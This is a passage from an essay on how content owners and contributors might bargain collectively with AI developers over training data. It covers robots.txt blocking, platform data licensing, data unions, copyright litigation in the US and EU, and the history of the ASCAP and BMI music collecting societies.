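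One reason a refusal achieves so little is that other sites have already copied the material. When the New York Times tried to remove its content from OpenAI's models in 2023, Vincent's Data Leverage Blog called it a data strike and raised the question of whether it would have a large impact on ChatGPT. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, filtering out the refusing sites reduced the share of documents containing a long verbatim match with Times text only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. The model trained without those sites answered 27.5 per cent of questions drawn from Times articles correctly, compared with 28.9 per cent for the model trained with them.

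Medical sites mattered more. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the refusing sites, then continued its training both with and without the refused medical material. With the material, the model scored 63.0 on questions about biomedical research and 46.9 on a test of public health and science, compared with 61.4 and 44.5 without it. Adding the refused news, or the refused maths and science, brought no consistent gain. The medical material hardly helped in a much shorter training run, so specialised sources may matter more once a model has learned the basics.

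Both models in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment shows how easily other pages replace the missing ones. It gives little evidence about what happens when a developer runs short of text. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with larger models or more refusals. Still, a general newspaper seems to have very little bargaining power over pre-training, and a medical publisher somewhat more.

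### The refusals that websites have already made

Website owners have carried out the largest refusal so far, mostly without organising. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains behind three public training collections from 2016 to April 2024. The share of tokens in these collections from sites that completely blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent in April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and among the large news sites from 3 per cent to nearly 45 per cent.

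These sites were selective about which crawlers they blocked. Among the largest domains in one collection, sites with 25.9 per cent of the tokens blocked OpenAI, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic, 9.8 per cent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 per cent for Meta. The figure for Google's search crawler was only 1.0 per cent, presumably because it brings the sites readers. A site that blocks only OpenAI leaves its pages open to OpenAI's competitors, and possibly to Common Crawl, which OpenAI also uses.

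The spread of blocking may have slowed since. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises an earlier study of popular sites, which found that rules for AI crawlers surged at first and then grew more slowly. The study also found that a small but growing number of sites explicitly allowed the crawlers.

Counts of sites that block AI crawlers depend heavily on method. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular websites. It first reported that 25.2 per cent blocked OpenAI's training crawler in November 2026, but that figure included 715 sites that refused to show their robots.txt file. The corrected figure was 16.8 per cent of the 6,368 sites whose files it could read. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* gives a much higher figure for the world's top sites, but Zyte sells web scraping services and measured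 whether sites were closed to AI crawlers in general, provided the crawlers obey robots.txt. None of these figures can be compared directly with those of Longpre and colleagues, who counted tokens.

### Whether crawlers obey

A robots.txt file is only a request. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested instructions of increasing strictness and found that bots were most likely to obey a request to slow down and least likely to obey one to stay out entirely. Crawlers for AI assistants and AI search complied more than the researchers had expected, ranking just behind those used for search engine optimisation, but individual bots varied widely. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, reported that visits from AI harvesting bots had risen by more than 60 per cent in a year.

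A site can go further and refuse to serve pages to bots it recognises, but few do this thoroughly. DataDome, which sells such protection, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites. 65.3 per cent of the sites let all ten through, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026).

Cloudflare can block AI crawlers for many sites at once because its network carries traffic between a large part of the web and its visitors. Rijo (2026) reported in August, in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, that the company now enforced some refusals on its own network. It had also begun to rewrite customers' robots.txt files to match their chosen preferences, and ad-funded websites now disallowed AI training by default.

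A default like this avoids the free-rider problem Olson described, because site owners who do nothing still take part. Participation can therefore reach a level that no data union has come near. But Cloudflare chooses the default and could change it if that suited its business. Its customers are also website owners, not the people who write for or post on those sites.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, which lets websites charge AI companies for crawling their pages. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns a price. The crawler can agree to pay and get the page, or leave without it. Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

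This can win payment and, in a sense, consent, since a site can refuse or charge. But it doesn't require the developer to promise anything about what it will build with the page. Each site also sets its own price, so even thousands of sites have little more power than the contributors who bargained individually in the earlier example.

### Reddit and Stack Overflow: the platform holds the right to sell

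Forum users usually keep the copyright in their posts, but the terms of service give the platform a broad licence to reuse them. Platforms had reason to start charging for this material. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes a "paradox of reuse", in which AI services answer questions with content from sites like Reddit and Stack Exchange and send fewer readers back to those sites.

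In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, the channel through which outside software reads the site. Its chief executive said Reddit shouldn't give its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. But the fees also hit independent apps that people used to read and moderate Reddit. In June volunteer moderators closed several thousand communities to the public, most of them for two days.

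The moderators wanted cheaper access for apps, so they were protesting against a restriction on Reddit's data, not against AI developers. Reddit exempted some moderation tools and non-commercial apps for people with disabilities from the fees, but otherwise kept them. It told moderators it could replace them if their communities stayed closed. Apollo, one of the best-known independent apps, shut down at the end of the month.

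The blackout didn't stop Reddit from licensing the archive to Google early the next year, for the $60 million a year mentioned above, and then to OpenAI. Reddit had about 73 million daily users at the end of 2023. If it had shared Google's fee equally among them, each would have received about 80 cents a year.

Volunteer moderators at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, got further. Many of them stopped work in June 2023 after the company told them to leave up most answers they suspected of being written by AI. The strike ended about two months later with an agreement on how moderators could identify and remove such answers, and with commitments from the company to keep publishing copies of the site's data.

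In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI, and some users tried to delete or deface their best answers in protest. The company restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Under its terms, users had granted an irrevocable licence to their answers, so the protest had no legal force.

The moderators' protest worked better than the users' deletion of old answers because the moderators withheld work the company needed every day, while the users tried to take back answers it already had. The moderators won a limit on AI-written answers on Stack Overflow, but it did not bind OpenAI or any other developer.

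### How a data union works

A data union tries to give contributors something of their own to sell. The usual process goes like this:

1. A person joins by installing an app that records her activity, or by asking a platform for a copy of her data, which EU privacy law entitles her to.
2. She authorises the union to use certain data for certain purposes, and can usually change her mind later.
3. The union combines her data with other members' data, cleans it, and removes details that identify people.
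4. It looks for buyers and agrees on a price and conditions. In a cooperative, the members elect the people who decide these policies.
5. It deducts its costs and pays the members, either equally or according to what each supplied.

Data unions would find it hard to pay members fairly for AI training data, because measuring how much one person's data improved a model takes a lot of computation and gives imprecise results. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* argues that research on this problem could support collective action by contributors. The payments are also small. A union with 100,000 members that sold $1 million of data a year and spent 30 per cent of it on costs would pay each member $7 a year.

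Driver's Seat Cooperative, founded in the United States around 2019, belonged to ride-hailing and delivery drivers. Its app recorded their trips and earnings and showed them what they really made per hour. The cooperative sold combined data to public agencies studying local traffic and gig work, and planned to share the profits with members. The app gave drivers a reason to join that did not depend on data sales, the kind of members-only benefit Olson recommended. The cooperative appears to have closed since.

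Swash pays people for browsing data they share through a browser extension. It has advertised hundreds of thousands of members, and its likely customers are advertisers and market researchers. It pays in its own cryptocurrency token, which has lost most of its value since 2021, so members bear a risk unrelated to the value of their data.

MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative founded in 2015, does not pay people for their data. Account holders give or refuse consent for each medical study that would use their records, and research projects pay for the service. The cooperative has lasted far longer than many commercial data ventures, possibly because its members did not join for the money.

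The attempt closest to frontier AI began in 2024, when the start-up Vana invited Reddit users to request copies of their own data and pool them. Members were to vote on which AI developers could license the collection. About 140,000 people reportedly signed up, and Reddit objected that Vana was exploiting its system for data requests. (Vana's co-founder is the Kazlauskas whose work on data prices appears earlier in this account, and who has an interest in the success of data unions.)

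No frontier developer is publicly known to have negotiated with any of these four organisations. This is unsurprising for the first three, because language models are not mainly trained on traffic patterns, browsing records or medical files. The Reddit users did have suitable data, but Google and OpenAI could license the same posts from Reddit, along with everybody else's. A platform keeps its users' data when they request a copy, so the union had nothing exclusive to offer.

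Data unions might do better with material that developers don't have yet. Vincent argued on his blog in March 2025 that more capable research systems were creating a new source of bargaining power in evaluation data, which developers use to test the quality of a model's work. A group of specialists that created such tests could keep them private until a developer agreed to terms. The group would be selling new expert work, much as annotators do.

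### Europe's rules for data intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, gives data cooperatives a legal definition. Their members can be individuals or small businesses, and one of their main purposes is to negotiate the terms on which others may process members' data. This is close to what Posner and Weyl had in mind.

A cooperative or other data intermediary must notify a national authority before it starts. It must keep the service in a separate legal entity and may not use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests. Without these rules, an intermediary that also trained models or sold advertising might favour its own business over its members.

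But the Act does little for bargaining power. It does not require AI developers to negotiate, and members must still give their own consent to the use of their personal data. It also excludes services that mainly deal in copyrighted content, so an organisation that licensed novels or news articles would fall outside these provisions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to merge the Act into another law, make registration voluntary for intermediaries, and relax the requirement for a separate legal entity. These changes would make a data cooperative cheaper to run, but developers could still ignore the cooperative.

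## The legal right to refuse training

A data cooperative can sell permission to use its members' data only if developers need that permission. If the work is already on the open web and the law lets anyone copy it for training, developers can use it even if the cooperative refuses, so the 100 united contributors in the earlier example would get a fee of zero instead of 50.

Many groups are somewhere in between, because nobody knows what a court would decide. Suppose the contributors have a one-in-four chance of winning damages of 40, and a lawsuit would cost both sides the same. Their expected award is 10, so the two sides should settle for about that much. The fee then depends on what a court might award, not on how much the work adds to the model.

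In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules, under which others need the holder's consent to override a right, from liability rules, under which others can override it by paying damages. The difference matters to a group that wants more than money. In the earlier example, the limit on use cost the developer 20 and was worth 30 to the members. A group that could withhold its work got the limit plus a fee of 25. A group with only a damages claim worth 10 would have to give up the claim and pay the developer another 15 to get the same limit.

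### Fair use in the United States

Training a model involves copying works, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. American developers' main defence is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" purpose, one that does something new with the work, counts strongly in the defendant's favour. Judges apply this test case by case after the copying has happened, so a developer can train a model before a court decides whether the copying was fair use.

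Two federal judges in San Francisco applied the fair use doctrine to language models in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write. He also approved of Anthropic buying and scanning printed books. But he found that the company had infringed copyright by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library".

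In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 authors but explained how others might win. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works, a harm known as market dilution. The 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of this harm and got no remedy for the training. Their separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files continued.

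A single author's book contributes almost nothing to the flood of AI-generated works. This makes market dilution hard for her to prove, and she has little bargaining power for much the same reason. Sag (2026) makes this a legal objection in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, arguing that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms.

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about dilution, but both rejected the plaintiffs' claim that unlicensed training had cost them licence fees. That claim matters most for bargaining. Both judges said that copyright doesn't entitle authors to a market in licences for a transformative use. Counting the fees as harm would be circular, because a fee is lost only if the developer owed it.

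### What the Bartz settlement paid for

Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated library. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026 and awarded the authors' lawyers a little over $101 million of the $187.5 million they requested.

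The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* announced a first instalment of $2,203.56 per work, roughly 70 per cent of the total, for late November.

The price reflects the law on piracy more than the value of books to Claude. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each eligible work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so Anthropic paid about four times the minimum. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have avoided this liability by buying a copy of each book. At $20 a copy, 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million. A developer can therefore buy copies instead of negotiating a licence.

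Authors who settled with Anthropic won little beyond payment. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the class, explains in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that they gave up only claims over conduct up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over Claude's output, and Anthropic got no licence for future training. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it certified that it had not used them in any commercial model, so the settlement did not require it to retrain any models.

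The class action worked well as collective action because it included every eligible rightsholder who did not opt out, which avoided Olson's free-rider problem without asking anybody to strike or pay dues. But it excluded duplicates and books that weren't registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which helps explain why 7 million downloads yielded fewer than half a million covered works. Hardly any forum users register their posts. Lawyers negotiated the terms and a judge approved them, while members who disagreed could only object or leave. Some authors and publishers left and are suing Anthropic separately.

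### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first American appeal court to rule on fair use in AI training, in a case about a much smaller system. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained an AI search engine on about 25,000 legal memos. Many of the questions in the memos came from headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judgment, written by editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. The court held that this was not fair use.

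In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's headnotes for a very similar purpose. She also said that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it returned passages from existing judgments and did not generate new text.

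The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had gone further on licensing than the San Francisco judges. He found harm to a potential market for Westlaw content as AI training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026). The appeal court upheld his order, but its summary of its reasons rests on direct competition and similar purpose, which fit a competing search tool better than a general chatbot. ROSS is liable for copying 2,243 headnotes, and the amount of any damages is still undecided. The company is defunct, so it has no product to retrain.

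*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour broad access to knowledge, takes nearly the opposite view. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for doing fair use a disservice and getting merger wrong. Merger is the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea, as may be true of a one-sentence statement of law. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

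The litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft is one obvious test of this right. It combines suits by the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The parties asked him in September 2026 to rule on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds support the plaintiffs. The US Justice Department supports OpenAI, and told the court that required licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

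In its own brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for training licences already exist, citing deals by news agencies, publishers and record companies. Sag answers that copyright owners can't control markets for transformative uses, that a licence bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit doesn't prove a broader market, and that internet-scale licensing is impossible. OpenAI's stated policy of paying for closed archives but not for public web pages fits Sag's account, although OpenAI is being sued over public web pages and could hardly adopt a policy of paying for them.

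An older case from the same appeal circuit may help organised suppliers. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the court held that fair use did not cover an oil company researcher's photocopying of journal articles. One reason was that Texaco could have bought a licence through the Copyright Clearance Center, which publishers had helped set up. A working collective licence can therefore strengthen the legal right it depends on. But the court did not consider Texaco's copying transformative, so the precedent may be of little use if Stein finds that training is transformative.

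The plaintiffs assert copyright in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), and the news publishers among them seek damages for each article. Even at the minimum of $750 per work, damages for all the works would total $8.1 billion, though the court could well count far fewer. In its original complaint, the Times also asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. American copyright law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies, so a court could require retraining, but that would be a drastic use of a discretionary power.

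### Europe's opt-out

The text and data mining exception in the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For material on the public web, the reservation has to be machine-readable. A separate exception lets research organisations copy for scientific research, and rightsholders can't opt out of this exception.

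The opt-out gives commercial suppliers a right to refuse, and they can use it collectively. The French music society Sacem reserved the rights in its whole catalogue in October 2023. But the exception treats silence as permission, which reverses the usual rule of copyright. A reservation also comes too late for a model that a developer has already trained lawfully.

A reservation can also fail because of its form. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets. The ban on automated copying on the photo agency's website was written in ordinary English, and the court was not satisfied that software could have interpreted it in 2021, when LAION collected its data.

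Developers can also train outside Europe, but the EU's AI Act requires them to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and its Recital 106 applies that expectation to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the American government's position. However, a recital only guides how a law is interpreted, and fines under the Act go to public funds, so contributors would have to sue separately for damages.

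### Does the model contain a copy?

GEMA, the German music collecting society, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that the memorised text was itself a copy. The text and data mining exception did not cover this copy, because analysing a text doesn't require keeping it in the finished model. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

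The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the nine lyrics and to disclose how it had used them. It also found the company liable for damages but did not set the amount. It did not order retraining, though a ban on storing lyrics in a model could arguably require it, since filtering the output would leave the memorised text in place. OpenAI has appealed. If the ruling stands, it will help GEMA sell the AI licence it already offers.

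GEMA sued Suno, an AI music generator, alleging that its output very closely resembled six songs. The ruling of 31 July 2026 is not final. Any order that survives an appeal will directly cover only those six songs, although GEMA could use the precedent when it negotiates over the rest of its catalogue.

A week before the Munich ruling against OpenAI, a London judge took a different view of what a model contains. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the model was trained in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about watermarks in some generated images, and Stability did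 not have to retrain. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question.

The facts differed because ChatGPT could recite the lyrics in the Munich case. Still, the disagreement affects where suppliers can refuse training. If a model contains copies of their work, they can challenge it in any country where the developer offers it. Otherwise, they may have a claim only where the training happened, and the developer can choose a country with permissive rules.

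### News that a chatbot looks up

News publishers may end up with a stronger right over the articles a chatbot retrieves than over the articles it was trained on. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over both uses in the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. In an opinion on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training.

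According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Gemini's answers could infringe a publisher's rights by getting round an effective barrier, such as a paywall, to reach an article, or by reusing an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. The Wikimedia Foundation has argued for a similar division under American law. According to Rijo, the foundation told Judge Stein that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not.

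Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court, and it proposes only an interpretation of the law, so the Hungarian court would still have to decide whether Google owes anything. Even so, publishers could bargain more effectively over retrieval than over training, because a chatbot needs new articles every day.

Szpunar thinks his approach leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position". Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, disputes this using the opinion's own facts. Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may disappear from the search results that bring it readers. If Google loses one publisher's articles, it can answer from another's. Schrepel counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion and found no source for 18. His objection is convincing for Google, but weaker for a developer without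 a search engine, because a publisher loses much less by blocking that developer's crawler.

Even a strong right for publishers may do little for the people who write the articles. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, by a group of copyright scholars, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy without resolving how creators give consent or how revenue is divided.

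### What copyright doesn't let anyone refuse

Copyright protects how a work expresses something, but not the facts in it. A newspaper that wins every argument above still can't stop a chatbot from reporting, in new words, what the newspaper discovered. Copyright doesn't protect style either. An illustrator can object if a model reproduces her pictures, but usually not if it produces new ones in her style, even though the new ones may harm her income more. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) observes that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences.

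Copyright is little help to forum users, who have already licensed their posts to the platform, but European privacy law gives them another way to refuse. In May 2025 a German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court declined, partly because users could object individually. Since the association could not refuse on everyone's behalf, each person had to find and use the opt-out.

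Annotators get even less from copyright. An annotator who picks the better of two answers has probably created nothing that copyright protects. One who writes an example answer may have, but her contract usually transfers any rights to the vendor or its client. She can refuse future work, so her position is closer to a striking employee's than a novelist's.

The largest gap in the legal right to refuse training concerns models already in use. Neither the *Bartz* settlement nor the *Getty* ruling made a developer withdraw or retrain a model, and an order about nine lyrics would leave a language model almost unchanged. The 2021 order to delete facial recognition models came from a consumer protection agency that accused the company of deceiving its users. Copyright owners have yet to win anything comparable against a frontier developer, so unpublished work is still what they can withhold most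 effectively.

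## How music collecting societies gained power, and what they gave up for it

Songwriters can't keep a published song to themselves either, because anyone with the sheet music can perform it. No writer could visit every bar and concert hall to ask for payment. Collecting societies solved this by licensing many writers' songs together, and they have succeeded on a scale no data union has approached.

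The societies in CISAC, their international federation, collected about €15.5 billion for creators in 2025, according to Schlinger (2026), in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen*. That was 11.3 per cent more than the year before, but the total included an American body's figures for the first time. Without them, growth would have been about 5.4 per cent, slower than the 6.6 per cent in CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). Music brought in 90 per cent of the 2024 total, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*, so writers of books and articles have much less of a record to build on.

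### How a collecting society works

A society first needs songwriters and publishers to give it particular rights, most often the right to perform their songs in public, which includes broadcasting and streaming. Members of the two largest American societies, ASCAP and BMI, can still license their songs directly, but Germany's GEMA normally takes the rights exclusively, so its members can't undercut it.

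The society then sells a blanket licence, which covers its whole catalogue for a single fee. A radio station with this licence can play any song in the catalogue without asking first. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue that collective licences work best when negotiating over each use would cost more than the use is worth. (Their publisher, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells such licences.)

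Broadcasters and streaming services usually pay a share of their revenue, while a bar pays a flat fee based on things like its size. Neither payment depends on which songs they play, because the society charges for access to everything and works out afterwards what each song should earn. This avoids the loss that contributors in the earlier example suffered by bargaining one at a time.

To divide the money, a society has to find out what people played. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) summarised more than 5,000 public comments on how American societies do this. Streaming services send the societies detailed reports. ASCAP once paid people to listen to the radio and write down the songs, but software now recognises them. Concerts are harder to monitor. According to an association of talent agencies, ASCAP directly tracks only the 2,500 biggest shows, and BMI the 300 biggest tours. Bars and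 shops seldom report anything, so the societies divide their fees using data from other users, such as radio stations.

The Copyright Alliance (2025) reports that ASCAP alone distributed $1.696 billion in 2024. *Licensing of Text for Generative AI* (Smith, 2025) puts overheads at about 10 per cent for ASCAP and 4 to 6 per cent for SoundExchange, which collects for recordings. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects songwriters' royalties for copies made in streaming, reported overheads of 3.07 per cent for 2023, which American law requires the streaming services to pay. A survey of societies around the Pacific found overheads of 5 to 30 per cent.

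Smith, general counsel of an association of news publishers, also mentions rumours that some AI licensing start-ups ask for 25 to 50 per cent of licensing fees. At 50 per cent, creators would receive $50 of every $100 in fees, compared with about $90 at ASCAP.

### From a restaurant to the radio

Composers, lyricists and publishers founded ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, in New York in 1914. American law already gave them a right over public performances for profit. But restaurants argued that their performances were not for profit because they charged for the food, not the music.

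The composer Victor Herbert, one of ASCAP's founders, sued Shanley's, a Broadway restaurant where singers had performed one of his songs. In *Herbert v. Shanley* (1917), the Supreme Court ruled for Herbert. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the music was part of what diners paid for, even if they bought no ticket. ASCAP had existed for three years, but the ruling meant that restaurants and hotels needed to buy licenses for the music it represented.

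Radio soon became a much bigger customer. ASCAP controlled most of the popular songs that stations wanted, and in 1923 broadcasters formed their own trade association to fight that control. By 1940 ASCAP was charging stations 5 per cent of their receipts.

### The year radio did without ASCAP

ASCAP's contracts with the broadcasters expired at the end of 1940. ASCAP offered new ten-year licences with some reductions for smaller stations and a fee of 7½ per cent for the networks. According to a history in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950), these terms would have raised ASCAP's income from radio by an estimated 70 to 100 per cent. The magazine called the offer an obvious attempt to split the industry, but the broadcasters rejected it together.

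The broadcasters had been preparing since 1939 by setting up their own society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI). They thought it needed at least $1.5 million. By January 1940 they had only about $900,000 in assured funds, but they went ahead.

BMI had less than a year to find enough music for the whole industry. It licensed the performance rights to about 2,500 songs, mostly hillbilly, cowboy and folk music, from one publisher for ten years, and bought another 2,000 pieces outright. By June its staff were producing about seven new songs a week, along with 25 arrangements of out-of-copyright music.

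BMI also offered songwriters a simpler deal. ASCAP divided its money partly by rating its members, which caused constant arguments among them. BMI paid a writer one cent each time a station broadcast a song, so 20 performances on a network of 50 stations earned $10. Time reported that some of the first cheques were as small as $2.45 because an accountant had left out the network performances. BMI corrected the mistake and distributed $150,000 among more than 1,000 publishers and composers.

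On 1 January 1941 the networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP's songs. They filled the time with BMI's catalogue and old music, and Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" (1854) became the best-known song of the boycott. Listeners seem to have tolerated the change. BMI's general manager told the broadcasters' convention that record companies had sold more than ten million records of songs by BMI and its affiliated publishers, according to the broadcasters' association (NAB, 1941).

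The smaller Mutual network settled in May 1941, agreeing to pay ASCAP 3 per cent on its commercial network programmes until the end of 1944 (Bodec, 1941, *What ASCAP-Mutual Deal Implies*, Variety). NBC and CBS negotiated a rate of 2.75 per cent but wanted their affiliated stations to share the cost. Broadcasting (1941) reported that many NBC affiliates had not replied and that some broadcasters opposed the terms. ASCAP's songs returned to the two big networks in late October, after a ten-month absence.

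A BMI official gave the following estimates to a broadcasters' convention in May 1942, in a speech reported by Broadcasting (1942).

| Payments by the radio industry | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| To ASCAP in 1940 | 5.2 |
| To ASCAP in 1941, if the old terms had continued | 6.6 |
| To ASCAP under its 1940 demand | 9.0 |
| Most it could owe ASCAP in 1942 under the settlement | 3.6 |
| Expected by ASCAP from contracts already signed | 2.5 |
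| Expected by BMI from contracts already signed | 1.5 |

BMI had every reason to exaggerate its victory, but the broadcasters fairly clearly won lower fees. ASCAP had asked for about $9 million a year and settled for at most $3.6 million. The broadcasters expected to pay about $4 million for both catalogues, less than they had paid for ASCAP's alone in 1940. Compared with ASCAP's demand, that would save them about $5 million a year, enough to cover the $1.5 million they had wanted for BMI in less than four months.

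The broadcasters had improved their outside option, much as the free archive did for the developer in the earlier example, though ASCAP's songs had not become worse. BMI's manager claimed that by May 1942 two thirds of the music on the air came from outside ASCAP. Most stations still wanted ASCAP's songs, and 635 commercial stations had signed new contracts, but they could now bargain over the price.

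ASCAP had also helped its opponents by admitting few writers of country music or blues. BMI offered these writers money they hadn't been getting, and got a catalogue in return. A society for AI training that represented only established authors would leave developers a similar alternative, because a competing society could still sign up everyone else.

Data contributors would be in a weaker position than the music collecting societies were. Radio stations needed permission every evening, so the boycott affected their programmes from the first day, whereas a developer can keep using a model it has already trained. The broadcasters also had to build most of their substitute from scratch, while AI developers already have the open web and synthetic data. Developers have far more money than a 1940 radio station did, and any one of them could pay for new material without organising the rest of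 the industry.

### The duty to license everyone

Meanwhile, the US Justice Department was pursuing BMI and ASCAP under antitrust law because each pooled the songs of writers who would otherwise compete. Early in 1941, while ASCAP's songs were still off the air, both societies accepted consent decrees, which are settlements that a court enforces.

Later amendments made the decrees stricter. ASCAP and BMI must now license all their music to anyone who asks, and a federal court sets the price if the two sides can't agree, as Courthouse News explains. ASCAP has been subject to this "rate court" since 1950 and BMI since 1994. A user can start playing the music as soon as it applies for a licence, even if there is no agreed price yet. Neither society can therefore withhold its songs to get a better deal.

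In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the decrees turned a property rule into a liability rule. A society can still charge for a performance, but it generally can't forbid one. It could in theory offer a discount to customers who accept a limit on use. In the earlier example, the limit cost the developer 20 and was worth 30 to the members. If the court set the fee at 25, the society could cut it to 3 in return for the limit, and both sides would gain. If the fee were 15, even a free licence wouldn't persuade the developer, so the society would have to pay it as well.

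Germany reached a similar arrangement by statute. GEMA must license its rights to anyone on reasonable terms. If a user disputes the price, the user can pay the amount it accepts, deposit the rest, and use the music. German courts have allowed a collecting society to refuse a licence in exceptional cases, but disliking a customer's product would probably not be enough. GEMA can sue AI companies that use its songs without a licence, and has done so, but its duty to license would make it hard to turn away one that asks for a licence and pays. EU law also requires collecting societies to negotiate in good faith and on objective, non-discriminatory terms.

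ASCAP and BMI have tried to loosen their decrees. The Justice Department opened a review at their request in 2014 and decided two years later to change nothing. Roberts (2016), in *The Music Industry Just Lost a Big Fight with the Government*, called the decision a major setback for music publishers. Next TV's *It's Official* reported that broadcasters were pleased. A second review also left the decrees unchanged, after drawing more than 800 public submissions, according to Delrahim's *Statement of the Department of Justice on the Closing* (2021). MusicRow's *Music Industry Responds to DOJ Consent Decree Review Ending Without Action* (2021) reported that the heads of both societies were disappointed.

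The American decrees apply to performance, and training a model involves copying, so they would not cover a new society for AI training. But the society would face the same antitrust law, and the more of the supply it controlled, the more likely regulators would be to demand similar restrictions. This is a serious obstacle to restraining developers through a collecting society, because a small society's refusal to license would do them little harm, and one large enough for its refusal to matter may lose the right to refuse.

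### Where rightsholders can still refuse

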